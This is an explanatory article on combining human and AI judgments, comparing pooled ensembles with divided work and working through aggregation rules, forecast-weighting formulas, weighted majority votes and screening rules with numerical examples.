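# Pooling human and AI decisions versus dividing the work between them

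## What it means for a person and an AI model to share a decision

A person and an AI model can share a decision in two broad ways. In specialisation, they divide the work, so that each does different subtasks or handles different cases. In ensembling, also called pooling, both judge the same case independently and a rule combines their answers into one. People have pooled each other's judgments for centuries, and computer scientists routinely pool the outputs of several models. Ensembles that contain both a person and an AI model have had much less attention.

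### One hiring decision, four arrangements

Suppose two managers decide together whether to hire each applicant, and their firm acquires an AI model that predicts how well applicants will do in the job. In *Human-AI Ensembles*, Choudhary, Marchetti and colleagues (2023) describe four ways the firm could use the model.

| | Ensemble | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| **Augmentation** (the model joins both managers) | Both managers and the model each judge whether to hire the candidate, and a rule combines the three answers. | The model decides whether the candidate reaches a threshold on measurable skills. The two managers then decide whether to hire. |
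| **Automation** (the model replaces one manager) | The remaining manager and the model each judge whether to hire the candidate, and a rule combines the two answers. | The model applies the skills threshold. The remaining manager then decides whether to hire. |

The rows concern staffing. Augmentation means adding an AI model while keeping every person already involved, and automation means replacing a person with one. The columns concern who does what. Choudhary and colleagues call the two distinctions "orthogonal", meaning that neither determines the other. For example, knowing that the firm kept both managers doesn't reveal whether the model has a say in the hire itself or only filters résumés. Public argument about AI at work is mostly about who keeps a job, but whether the decisions improve depends a great deal on who does what.

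The table starts with two managers for a reason. With only one, replacing the manager would leave the model on its own, and there would be nothing to pool. (When a firm should add a model and when it should replace someone is the subject of the paper's second proposition, which turns on how much the people's errors differ from one another.)

In *Artificial Intelligence and Management*, Raisch and Krakowski (2021) use the same two words differently. For them, automation means that a machine takes over a human task, and augmentation means that people work closely with a machine to perform one. They argue that a firm can't simply pick one, because each keeps creating a need for the other. At the bank JP Morgan Chase, experienced human-resources managers spent a year working with an AI system to find predictors of job performance and remove biased ones. The bank then automated the assessment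 of candidates. But the managers still set the system's objectives beforehand and choose among the candidates it suggests, so automating the assessment led them to work more closely with the machine on the tasks before and after it. And if future bankers need data-science skills that don't appear in the old employee records, the managers will have to rework the model.

None of what they describe is ensembling. The managers teach the system, set its aims and pick from its shortlist, but no rule combines a manager's assessment of a candidate with the system's assessment of the same candidate. *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans* (Fügener, Walzner and Gupta, 2025) uses "augmentation" to mean a person and an AI model working on the same judgment task, which is closer to ensembling. Readers therefore have to check which sense of "augmentation" an author intends.

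### Answers and the rules that combine them

A member of an ensemble is any person or AI model that contributes a judgment to it. In an estimation task, which computer scientists call regression, each member's answer is a number, such as the sales a recruit will bring in during the first year. In a classification task, each member's answer is one of a fixed set of options, such as hire or reject.

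Many decisions can be made from either numerical predictions or yes-or-no answers, and the choice can change the outcome. Suppose a firm hires anyone with a predicted performance score above 60, and for one candidate the manager predicts 58 and the model predicts 90. The average is 74, so the firm hires the candidate. If it had asked each for a yes or no instead, the vote would have been tied.

The procedure that turns the members' answers into one is the aggregation rule. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, define it formally. If the members' answers are J₁, J₂, …, Jₙ, an aggregation rule is a function F that returns a single collective answer:

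J = F(J₁, J₂, …, Jₙ)

Averaging is one rule for pooling answers. The median rule takes the middle answer, and the plurality rule takes the most common one. A firm could also require unanimity and hire only when every panel member says yes. Some rules work only for certain kinds of answer. Averaging needs a scale on which arithmetic makes sense, so a panel that grades candidates A, B or C can take a median grade but not a mean one.

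The median and the majority vote work well for crowds, but they need an extra rule when one person is paired with one model, because two different numbers have no middle value and a split vote between two members is a tie.

Pooling can also produce inconsistent results when the questions are linked. Dietrich and List imagine three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two. Each expert's figures are consistent. But the median estimates of €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers imply a GDP of €2,756 billion, while the median estimate of GDP is €2,900 billion. Averaging produces a mismatch too. Anyone pooling linked forecasts therefore has to decide which quantities to pool and which to calculate from the rest.

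### Dividing the work, checking it and taking advice

The right-hand column of the hiring table shows specialisation by subtask. In specialisation by case, called routing or deferral, a rule sends each case to either the person or the AI model. A common version leaves ordinary cases to the model and sends unusual ones to people. Choudhary and colleagues point out that this assumes that someone or something can detect the unusual cases, and that people do better on them. They cite online pricing algorithms that had learned from customers' past behaviour and failed when the COVID-19 pandemic abruptly changed how people travelled and shopped.

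Choudhary and colleagues also count it as specialisation when a person checks an AI model's output (a "gatekeeper") or trains the model (the "human in the loop"). Both look at the same cases as the model, but they don't form an ensemble with it because their tasks have different outputs. The model makes a prediction about the candidate, the gatekeeper approves or rejects that prediction, and the trainer improves the model, so there are never two independent answers to the same question for a rule to combine. In both roles, there would also be little point in letting the person overrule or correct the model unless the person were the better judge, an assumption that an ensemble doesn't require.

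AI advice, in which the person sees the AI's answer and then makes the final decision, is a borderline case. A manager who reads the model's score before deciding considers the whole case, as an ensemble member would, but the manager's answer is no longer independent of the model's. The manager also combines the two answers mentally, using an unwritten rule. For an ensemble, Choudhary and colleagues require that people not see the AI's decision before making their own. They suggest that a third person, who has made no prediction, receive both answers and apply the aggregation rule.

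*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments on people and AI systems working together. In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. General findings about "human–AI combinations" are therefore nearly always about people receiving advice from AI, and they may not apply when a formula combines the two answers.

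### Three standards of success

Whether a combination has succeeded depends on what one compares it with.

One way to judge a combined answer is to compare its accuracy with the average accuracy of the members. This comparison suits someone who cannot learn which member is the most accurate and might otherwise have to pick one at random.

A combination can also beat the person alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call this "human augmentation", though "augmentation" has other senses too. They note that human augmentation is useful where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation.

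A person and an AI achieve complementarity when their combined decisions are more accurate than those of either alone. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) define the term this way in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, and Vaccaro and colleagues call the same thing "human–AI synergy". This is the comparison that matters when a firm is free to use either by itself, because if the combination is less accurate than the better of the two, the firm would do better to use that one alone.

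One experiment shows how far the verdicts can diverge. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked people to spot fake hotel reviews and classify photographs of birds, among other tasks. Participants working with the AI saw its prediction for each item and, in some cases, a description of how accurate it was on items of that type. The AI was giving advice rather than acting as part of an ensemble, but the three comparisons work the same way. The accuracies below are from Vaccaro and colleagues, with the average of the human and AI accuracies added.

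| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Average of the two | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 64% | 69% |
| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 77% | 90% |

On the hotel reviews, the combination beat the average member by 5 points and the person alone by 14, but fell 4 points short of the AI alone. This is a large improvement for a website that must keep a human moderator, while a website that could have used the AI alone lost accuracy by involving the person. On the birds, the combination beat all three baselines, finishing 9 points above the better of the person and the AI.

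Beating the best member is always at least as hard as beating the average one, but how hard it is to beat the person alone depends on whether the person or the AI is better. The person was weaker than the AI on the hotel reviews, so "better than the person alone" was the easiest of the three standards. On the birds, that standard was as strict as complementarity because the person was stronger. A report that an AI tool "improved on unaided human performance" therefore means little unless the reader also knows how well the tool performs alone.

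### Error correlation, calibration and private information

Three further terms describe what the members bring to a combination.

Error correlation measures how closely two members' errors move together across cases. It is 1 when the errors rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when one member tends to guess too high where the other guesses too low. Suppose a manager predicts the sales of four recruits and misses by +10, −10, +10 and −10. If the model misses by the same amounts, the correlation is 1 and averaging the two predictions changes nothing. If the model instead misses by +10, +10, −10 and −10, its errors are just as large, but the correlation is 0 and the average misses by +10, 0, 0 and −10, so averaging eliminates two of the four errors.

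Calibration means that stated confidence matches accuracy. If a manager says "80% sure" about fifty hiring judgments and forty turn out right, the manager is calibrated at that level. If only thirty turn out right, the manager is overconfident, and a rule that weights answers by confidence will give this manager's answers too much weight. A person can be calibrated without being skilled. Someone who knows that 60% of recruits succeed, and who says "60%" about every applicant, is perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing among them.

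Private information is relevant information that the person has and the AI model does not. In hiring, Choudhary and colleagues give the examples of what a candidate said at interview, body language and facial expressions. Raisch and Krakowski mention a candidate's cultural fit, for which no codified data exist. Some private information is hard to put into words. Some would be easy to record, but privacy rules or regulation keep it from the model. What counts as private therefore depends partly on how a firm sets things up. If a firm transcribes its interviews and gives the text to the model, both the manager and the model have what the candidate said, though perhaps only the manager has an impression of how the candidate said it.

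### From juries to human–AI ensembles

The mathematics of pooling goes back to 1785, when the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet studied majority votes on questions with two possible answers, such as guilty or innocent. Under his theorem, described in the encyclopedia entry *Jury Theorems*, the chance of a wrong verdict shrinks towards zero as the jury grows, provided that each juror is more likely to be right than wrong and the jurors err independently. The classic example for numerical estimates came in 1907, when the statistician Francis Galton analysed 787 guesses from a livestock show in the west of England, where visitors had paid to guess the weight of an ox once slaughtered and dressed. Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, put the median, or middle guess, at 1,207 pounds and the true weight at 1,198. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, found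 copying slips in Galton's papers and corrected the median to 1,208 pounds and the true weight to 1,197, which was also the mean of all the guesses. Economists and statisticians took up combining forecasts in earnest after a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger, and the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) reports that combining forecasts is often better than trying to identify the single best one. Machine learning also pools the outputs of several models. In bagging, models learn from different random samples of the same data and then vote or average. In stacking, a further model learns how much weight to give each of the others. In boosting, each new model is trained with more focus on the cases that its predecessors got wrong.

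Researchers were pooling human judgments with statistical models before the current interest in AI. In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, Blattberg and Hoch (1990) combined managers' judgments with simple statistical models in five business forecasting situations. The combination beat both the manager and the model in all five. On average, its R², the share of variation that a forecast accounts for, was 0.09 (16%) higher than that of the better of the two. They also examined giving the two equal weight, the rule in their subtitle, "50% Model + 50% Manager".

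Choudhary and colleagues do not cite that paper, and the idea of averaging a manager's judgement with a model's did not originate with them. They add an account of when a mixed ensemble should beat both an all-human and an all-AI one, which their first proposition ties to the information available to each side. They also make a case for pooling when neither party is clearly more accurate at the task or at any part of it. In that case there is no reason to have each specialise in part of the work, and firms tend to leave such decisions entirely to people. They argue that pooling is still possible even if neither party is accurate enough to be trusted alone, provided that both do better than chance and err in different ways.

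Choudhary and colleagues make a narrower claim than their paper's title suggests. It concerns choices among options such as hires, investments and suppliers, in settings with plenty of past data, and it leaves out generative AI. Their theory is also normative, meaning that it is about what ought to work. They offer no data of their own and acknowledge that they could not point to widespread use of human–AI ensembles. They say only that, under the right conditions, an ensemble is "likely" to beat its best member.

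## Averaging two numerical estimates

When a person and an AI model each give a number, the simplest way to pool them is to take the midpoint. The midpoint is always at least as accurate as the person and the model are on average. Whether it is more accurate than the better of the two depends on how much they differ in accuracy and how strongly their errors are correlated.

### Error and diversity

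Forecasters often score an estimate by its squared error, the square of its distance from the true value. Under this score, the average of any set of estimates obeys an exact rule:

squared error of the average = average squared error − diversity

Diversity is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own mean. To prove the rule, split each member's error into two parts, the distance from the member's estimate to the mean and the distance from the mean to the truth. Then square the sum and average over the members. The cross term vanishes because the members' distances from their own mean add up to zero. That leaves

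average squared error = diversity + squared error of the average

which is the same rule rearranged. Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived it for groups of neural networks, with "ambiguity" as their word for diversity. Choudhary and colleagues take it from the social scientist Scott Page, who calls it the diversity prediction theorem.

With two members, diversity is the square of half the gap between their estimates, so a firm can calculate it before it knows the outcome. If a manager forecasts sales of 100 and a model forecasts 140, diversity is 20² = 400. The average squared error of the two forecasts must be at least that large, so at least one of them is off by 20 or more. If both forecast 120, diversity is zero and doesn't show whether either is wrong; both could be off by 50.

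Choudhary and colleagues illustrate the rule with two people estimating the length of a 5-metre pole. Cases A and B come from their paper, and case C is added here.

| Case | Estimates | Average | Squared error of the average | Average squared error | Diversity | Squared error of the better member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 m and 6 m | 5.5 m | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | 8 m and 6 m | 7 m | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
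| C | 4 m and 7 m | 5.5 m | 0.25 | 2.50 | 2.25 | 1 |

In all three cases the averaged estimate does better than the average member, as it must whenever the estimates differ. But in A and B it does worse than the better member. More diversity does not always make the average more accurate. The pair in B is four times as diverse as the pair in A, but its members are so much less accurate that their average misses by 2 metres, compared with half a metre in A.

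In case C the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth, which forecasters call bracketing. In any single case, the average can be closer to the truth than the better estimate only if the two estimates bracket the truth and the larger error is less than three times the smaller.

### When the midpoint beats the better member

Over many cases, the midpoint can come out ahead without bracketing every time. Suppose that both members are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero in the long run. Let s₁ be the standard deviation of the better member's errors (roughly, the size of a typical miss), s₂ the standard deviation of the weaker member's errors, and r the correlation between the two. The error of the midpoint then has the variance, or squared standard deviation,

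(s₁² + s₂² + 2r·s₁·s₂) / 4

The midpoint beats the better member when this is less than s₁². Multiplying by 4, dividing by s₁² and writing k for the ratio s₂/s₁ gives 1 + k² + 2rk < 4, or

k² + 2rk < 3

If two unbiased members are equally accurate, k is 1 and the condition holds for every correlation below 1, so averaging their estimates reduces the typical error. This is the mathematical basis for pooling when neither party is clearly better. If the members differ in accuracy but their errors are uncorrelated, averaging beats the better member alone as long as the weaker member's typical error is less than √3 (about 1.73) times the better member's. That limit falls to 1.30 at a correlation of 0.5 and to 1.05 at a correlation of 0.9.

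Suppose a model's sales forecasts typically miss by 10 units and a manager's by 12. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average of the two forecasts has an error variance of (100 + 144 + 72)/4 = 79, so its typical error is √79, or 8.9, which is 11% smaller than the model's. At a correlation of 0.9, the variance is (100 + 144 + 216)/4 = 115 and the typical error is 10.7, so the firm would do better to use the model alone. The average and the model are equally accurate at a correlation of 0.65.

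### Giving the better member more weight

A firm that knows the model is better can give it more than half the weight. In *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969), Bates and Granger combined two sets of airline passenger forecasts and used each set's past errors to choose its weight. They concluded that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set.

Let the better member have weight w and the weaker member 1 − w. The variance of the combined error is

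V = w²s₁² + (1 − w)²s₂² + 2w(1 − w)r·s₁·s₂

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight for the better member:

w* = (s₂² − r·s₁·s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂)

*Combination of Forecasts*, a set of lecture notes, works through this derivation for a company with an econometric model and a panel of regional sales managers. The derivation shows that equally accurate members should each get half the weight, whatever their correlation. It also shows that the best mix is never less accurate than the better member, because giving that member all the weight is one of the options.

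The weaker member's weight is

1 − w* = s₁(s₁ − r·s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂)

which reaches zero when r = s₁/s₂. At that correlation, the weaker member's error is equivalent to the better member's error plus unrelated noise, so the weaker member contributes nothing useful. For the model and the manager, this happens at 10/12, or about 0.83.

| Error correlation | Typical error of the midpoint | Manager's best weight | Typical error of the best mix |
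|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8 | 41% | 7.7 |
| 0.3 | 8.9 | 37% | 8.7 |
| 0.65 | 10.0 | 25% | 9.7 |
| 0.83 | 10.5 | 0% | 10.0 |
| 0.9 | 10.7 | −29% | 9.9 |

When the correlation is between 0.65 and 0.83, the midpoint is worse than the model alone, but the best weight on the manager's forecast is still positive. Above 0.83, it is negative. At 0.9, if the model forecasts 100 and the manager 107, the formula gives 98, which is further from the manager's forecast than the model's is. This makes sense if the manager tends to exaggerate the model's errors, because a forecast above the model's then suggests that the model's is also too high. But the error falls only from 10.0 to 9.9, and a firm would have to be very sure of the correlation to rely on this gain. Krogh and Vedelsby don't allow negative weights. Under their rule, a member that is too inaccurate or too closely correlated with the rest gets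 a weight of zero.

Hong, Lamberson and Page (2021), in *Hybrid Predictive Ensembles*, derive conditions on accuracy and correlation for keeping people involved in predictions. They conclude that people will probably always add value, because people are adaptable and unusual cases can mislead an AI. That value could be very small, as the formula for the weaker member's weight shows. Suppose the model's typical error is 10 and the person's is 30. The person should get a positive weight only if the correlation between their errors is below one third. Even at a correlation of 0.2, the person's best weight is under 5%, and the typical error falls only from 10 to 9.9. A plain average would be much worse than the model alone, with a typical error of about 16.7.

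### What shared bias does

The formulas so far assume that each member's errors average out to zero. Suppose the model and the manager both forecast 10 units too high on average, perhaps because both learned from years of faster growth. Averaging their forecasts removes none of this bias. At a correlation of 0.3, the typical error, including both bias and scatter, is √(100 + 100) = 14.1 for the model and √(79 + 100) = 13.4 for the midpoint. Averaging now reduces the typical error by 5%, down from 11% without the bias.

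Averaging can cancel or reduce biases that the members don't share. If the model is 10 too high on average and the manager 10 too low, the midpoint is unbiased and its typical error is 8.9 again, against 14.1 for the model. If only the manager is biased, by 10, the midpoint has half that bias. Its typical error is then √(79 + 25) = 10.2, slightly worse than the unbiased model's 10.

The correlation r doesn't capture a shared bias, because it measures how errors vary around each member's average. Two members' errors can have a correlation of 0 even if both always overestimate. The formulas apply to biased members if mean squared errors replace the variances and the average product of the two errors replaces r·s₁·s₂. In the example, a shared bias of 10 reduces the relative gain by about as much as raising the correlation from 0.3 to just under 0.5 would.

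Measuring how much the estimates differ doesn't reveal a bias they share. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that strongly biased networks in an ensemble tend to agree with one another, so the ensemble's error is about as large as the average member's.

Finding a shared bias requires a record of past outcomes. One remedy is to regress the outcomes on the two forecasts plus a constant, a method that Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, traces to Granger and Ramanathan, among others. The constant absorbs any steady bias, but the firm now has to estimate three numbers instead of one. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) proposes a simpler method that keeps the equal weights and adjusts the average by a fraction of its latest error. In the paper's opening example the fraction is one half, so if the last combined forecast was 10 too low, the next one goes up by 5. This helps only if errors tend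 to persist from one period to the next.

### Why equal weights are so hard to beat

In practice, the best weights often do worse than equal weights, though in theory they can't. According to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), the economists Stock and Watson named this finding the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004, though the evidence is much older. Clemen describes a forecasting competition in the early 1980s that covered 1,001 economic time series. Its organisers tried two ways of combining forecasts, and the simple average did better than the more elaborate method.

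The main explanation is that nobody knows the best weights. A firm has to estimate them from past cases, and the estimates are noisy. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, work out what the noise costs. If the estimated weight ŵ is independent of the new forecasts y₁ and y₂, it adds

var(ŵ) × var(y₁ − y₂)

to the variance of the combined forecast. If ŵ is not independent of the forecasts, the combination can also be biased even though neither member is.

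For two unbiased members, estimated weights beat equal weights only if the estimate is typically closer to the best weight than 50% is. At a correlation of 0.3, the model's best weight is 63%, so the estimate has to be accurate to within about 13 percentage points, which is hard to achieve. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the firm estimates the weight by least squares from n unrelated past cases, noise in the estimate multiplies the variance of the best mix by 1 + 1/(n − 2).

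| Method | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 8.9 |
| Weights estimated from 10 cases | 9.3 |
| Weights estimated from 30 cases | 8.9 |
| Weights estimated from 100 cases | 8.8 |
| Best weights, if the firm knew them | 8.7 |

The firm needs about 30 past cases before estimated weights do as well as equal weights, and even perfectly estimated weights would reduce the typical error by less than 2%. If the two members were equally accurate, estimating the weights could only make the combined estimate less accurate. Real records are usually less helpful than this calculation assumes, because the members' relative accuracy changes over time. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* lists such changes as a second reason why estimated weights perform worse than expected.

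A firm with a modest record can choose a method between equal weights and the full formula, such as ignoring the correlation and weighting each member by the inverse of its mean squared error. Smith and Wallis recommended this in 2009 for anyone who insists on estimating weights, and Clemen reports that two earlier studies also found it usually better to leave correlations out. In the example, this method gives the model 59% of the weight. If the firm knows the two error sizes, the typical error is still 8.7 at a correlation of 0.3, so leaving out the correlation adds almost nothing to the error. At a correlation of 0.9, the error would be 10.5, and the firm would do better to use the model alone.

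Another option is to rule out weights below 0% or above 100%. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) describes this as accepting a small bias in return for a large reduction in variance.

A third approach is to estimate the best weights and then move them part of the way towards equality. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, show that equal weights are optimal when every row of the table of error variances and covariances has the same sum. For two members, this means they are equally accurate. The further the data are from that condition, the less their method moves the weights towards equality. They tested it on forecasts of US stock returns from 13 predictors. At a one-month horizon, the blended weights forecast returns better than the historical average did, even in cases where equal weights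 and fully estimated weights both did worse. At horizons of one and two years, versions of the estimated weights did best.

The choice of weights may also matter less than the attention it gets would suggest. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that when two combinations use the same component forecasts, uncertainty in those forecasts can easily swamp the effect of weighting them differently.

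### Managers and statistical models

Averaging managers' estimates with models' is of little practical use unless the two make different mistakes. The classic evidence that they do is Blattberg and Hoch's *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* notes that Blattberg and Hoch combined the managers' forecasts with the models' instead of having managers adjust the models' output. *Effective Judgmental Forecasting in the Context of Fashion Products* describes the setting as catalogue fashion sales, where buyers predicted demand, and reports that an equally weighted average of the buyers' and a model's predictions was better than the buyers' alone.

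Blattberg and Hoch used cross-validation, which tests a formula on data not used to fit it. This matters because adding inputs to a formula never worsens its fit to the data it was fitted on. Their average gain in R² of 0.09, or 16%, implies a rise from roughly 0.56 to 0.65. This reduces the typical error by about a tenth, close to the reduction from using the midpoint in the worked example at a correlation of 0.3.

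*Combining SKU-level sales forecasts from models and experts* (2009), a much larger study, examined monthly sales forecasts for individual products at a pharmaceutical firm based in the Netherlands. A program at headquarters produced forecasts from past sales alone. About fifty experts in 37 countries received those forecasts and made their own, up to twelve months ahead. For each of the 444 combinations of country and horizon, the researchers tried 21 weights, from all expert to all model in steps of 5%, and recorded which gave the smallest error.

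A mix of the model's and the expert's forecasts was best in 89% of the combinations, the model alone in 6% and the expert alone in 5%. The best weights averaged close to 50%, as Blattberg and Hoch had suggested, but varied widely between experts. They were closer to 50% for experts whose forecasts more often fell on the opposite side of actual sales from the model's, at least at the shortest and longest horizons. The two forecasts fell on opposite sides only about 27% of the time.

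The 89% doesn't show how often a firm that fixed its weights in advance would have beaten the better member, because the researchers chose each weight on the same data they used to measure the error. With 19 mixtures and only two pure options to choose from, a mixture will usually have the lowest error if the members' errors differ at all. The experts had also seen the model's forecast before making their own, so the two forecasts were not independent.

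The experts were also biased. They tended to forecast higher than the model, especially for the months just ahead, while the model's forecasts were above and below actual sales about equally often. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) found similar optimism when people adjusted forecasts. Upward adjustments were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones. Large adjustments tended to help more than small ones, which often made the forecast worse.

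Franses (2011), in *Averaging model forecasts and expert forecasts*, offers a possible explanation for why averaging with a biased expert works. He splits an expert's forecast into a part that a statistical equation can reproduce and a part that comes from intuition. He argues that the average can be more accurate when the reproducible part dominates, and 1,221 cases supported this. If he is right, some of the benefit comes from averaging two models, one of them implicit in the expert's judgment, and a firm might get that share of the benefit by adding a second model instead of a person.

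The even split also reflects the models of the time. Blattberg and Hoch used simple database models, and the pharmaceutical firm's program used only past sales, so people and models were close enough in accuracy for equal weights to make sense. A firm with a much more accurate model would have a larger k and could lose accuracy by weighting the two equally.

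## Combining votes and confidence ratings

Unlike numerical estimates, yes-or-no answers have no midpoint. If a manager's answer is "hire" and a model's is "reject", only one is right, and the combined answer has to be one or the other.

### Two bare votes score the average

Suppose that a manager and a model each answer yes or no, and that a coin toss settles every disagreement. Let p_H be the share of cases the manager gets right, p_M the share the model gets right and b the share both get right. Then only the manager is right in p_H − b of the cases, and only the model in p_M − b. The pair is right whenever both members are, and half the time when just one is, so its accuracy is

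b + ½(p_H − b) + ½(p_M − b) = (p_H + p_M) / 2

The term b cancels. It is the only one that depends on error correlation, so the pair scores exactly the mean of its members' accuracies however their errors are related. A manager who is right 70% of the time and a model that is right 80% of the time score 75% together, five points below the model alone. (The proof also covers questions with more than two options, provided that the coin chooses between the two answers on the table.)

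Agreement between the two is still informative. If their errors are independent, they agree on 62% of cases and are right on 90% of those. But a coin flip gives the right answer in only half of the remaining 38%, so overall accuracy is back to 75%.

Weighting the votes doesn't help either, because with two voters the heavier vote always wins and the pair repeats that member's answers. A pair can beat its better member only by adding a third voter, using confidence ratings, or adopting a rule that treats a yes differently from a no.

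### A third voter

Three voters can't tie on a yes-or-no question. If each is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right in 34.3% of cases and exactly two are right in 44.1%, so the majority is right in 78.4%.

This gain can turn into a loss if the voters differ too much in accuracy. If two people are each right 60% of the time and a model is right 90% of the time, their majority vote is right only 79.2% of the time. The people rightly outvote the model in 3.6% of cases and wrongly outvote it in 14.4%, which leaves the majority 10.8 points below the model alone. *Jury Theorems* describes a general trade-off in which an extra voter makes it easier to overrule one member's mistake, but lowers the group's average accuracy if that voter is less accurate than the rest.

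The remedy is to give better voters more weight. According to *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013), Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that the best rule for independent voters of known accuracy p gives each one a weight equal to the log-odds of being right:

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

The answer with the larger total weight wins, assuming that yes and no were equally likely beforehand. A voter with 50% accuracy gets no weight, one at 60% gets 0.41 and one at 90% gets 2.20. The two people at 60% have a combined weight of 0.81, so they can never outvote the model at 90%, and the ensemble is also right 90% of the time. Six such people would all have to vote against the model to overrule it. People at 70% have a weight of 0.85 each, so two of them outweigh any model whose accuracy is below 84.5%. With two such people and a model at 80%, the log-odds rule is therefore the same as a simple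 majority vote, and it is right 82.6% of the time.

A firm has to estimate the accuracies from past cases, and when an accuracy is near 100%, a small error in the estimate can change the weight a lot. A model that was right on all 20 of its test cases would get an infinite weight. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) presents an algorithm that learns the weights while the group is already making decisions, with a mathematical bound on the accuracy lost during learning. The computation could become too complex with many voters.

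Independence is harder to achieve. People who never speak can still share evidence, concepts and working conditions, and *Jury Theorems* explains that these common causes usually make voters right or wrong together. Suppose three voters are each right 70% of the time, and two of them copy the third on separately chosen random halves of the cases and judge independently on the rest. The majority is then right 72.1% of the time, compared with 78.4% if all three always judged independently.

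### Calling a second person only for disagreements

When two people and a model vote, the second person's vote often makes no difference, because the first person and the model already have a majority if they agree. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) turn this into a procedure in *The hybrid confirmation tree*. A person and an AI model judge the case independently. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides. At least one person therefore approves every final decision.

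With independent errors, the accuracy of the tree is

p_H·p_M + p_H²(1 − p_M) + p_H·p_M(1 − p_H)

and the average number of people it needs per case is

2 − [p_H·p_M + (1 − p_H)(1 − p_M)]

If the people and the AI are each right 70% of the time, the tree is right 78.4% of the time and uses 1.42 people per case on average. Using three people instead, and asking the third only when the first two disagree, gives the same accuracy but takes 2.42 people per case. If the AI's accuracy rises to 75%, the tree's rises to 80.5%, which is better than either the AI alone or the three people. Under these assumptions, the tree beats both whenever the AI's accuracy is between 70% and 84.5%.

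Berger and colleagues then simulated the tree on six existing datasets in which people and an AI model had judged the same cases.

| Task | People | AI model | Tree's gain over a three-person majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, dermoscope images | 157 dermatologists | Image classifier | 10.4 points |
| Melanoma, other photographs | 145 dermatologists | Image classifier | 8.5 points |
| Deepfake videos | 132 online participants | Image classifier | 7.9 points |
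| Criminal rearrest | 400 online workers | Regression on age and prior crimes | 2.3 points |
| World events (Hybrid Forecasting Competition) | 111 online workers | Time-series model | 10.4 points |
| World events (ForecastBench) | 500 online participants | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.5 points |

The tree beat the three-person majority on every task while using 28% to 44% fewer people. It also beat majorities of 15 people. But it was less accurate than the AI alone on every task, including criminal rearrest, where the AI was only slightly better than the average person. The people and the AI agreed more often than their accuracies alone would predict. When the researchers included the measured correlations in their formulas, the results also showed the tree performing better than the people but worse than the AI.

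These results support replacing a panel of people with the tree, but they don't show that the tree is more accurate than the AI alone. Berger and colleagues' case for the tree therefore depends on human approval being valuable for legal reasons, for accountability or as a safeguard against unexpected AI failures.

Real use could also differ from the simulation. The second person in the simulation judged the case without knowing that anyone disagreed about it, whereas a real tiebreaker would know and might judge it differently. The version of Claude in the comparison dates from June 2024, so a current model would probably outperform the people by a wider margin.

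### Rules that favour one kind of error

Missing a cancer is usually worse than recalling a healthy patient for another test, so it makes sense to measure accuracy separately for people with and without the disease. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a reader flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom the reader clears.

Suppose a radiologist and an AI model each have 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and their errors are independent among patients with cancer and among those without it. The last two columns show each rule's results for 1,000 patients, 10 of whom have cancer.

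| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member alone | 80% | 90% | 8.0 | 99 |
| Act if either flags | 96% | 81% | 9.6 | 188 |
| Act only if both flag | 64% | 99% | 6.4 | 10 |

Suppose a human and an AI each catch 80% of cancers and wrongly flag 10% of healthy patients, and their errors are independent. If the pair acts when either member flags a patient, it misses only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cancers, but it clears only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of healthy patients. If it acts only when both flag the patient, it finds 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cancers and raises a false alarm for only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of healthy patients.

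Compared with one member alone, acting on either flag finds 1.6 more cancers but raises 89 more false alarms, or about 56 for each extra cancer. This is worthwhile if a missed cancer is more than about 56 times as bad as a false alarm. Below that ratio, requiring two flags is better, because it avoids 89 false alarms and misses only 1.6 more cancers than one member alone. One member alone is the best option here only in a three-way tie.

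This follows from the proof about coin tosses. A pair that settles disagreements with a coin acts on a single flag half the time, so its results are the average of those from the two rules. If the members are equally good, that average equals each member's own score, so if one rule does worse than a single member, the other must do better. The better rule can also raise plain accuracy. If half the patients had cancer, acting on either flag would be right 88.5% of the time, compared with 85% for one member.

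Correlated errors shrink both the gain in detection from acting on either flag and the loss from requiring two. If the radiologist and the AI each miss 20% of cancers and their errors are independent, 4% of cancers are missed by both, so acting on either flag finds 96% and requiring two flags finds 64%. If the same tumours are hard for both, so that 10% are missed by both, acting on either flag finds 90% and requiring two finds 70%.

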